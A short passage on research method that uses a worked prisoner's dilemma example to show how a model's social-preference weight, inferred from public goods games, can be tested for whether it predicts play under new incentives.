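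A weight on other players' points predicts how a model will play under new incentives. Suppose a model's contributions in single-round public goods games imply that it values others' points half as much as its own. As second mover in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it should then cooperate after a defection and defect after cooperation. If it reciprocates instead, the weight from the first game has failed to predict its play in the second. A researcher could then propose a weight that depends on how the partner has behaved, but would need a third game to test it.
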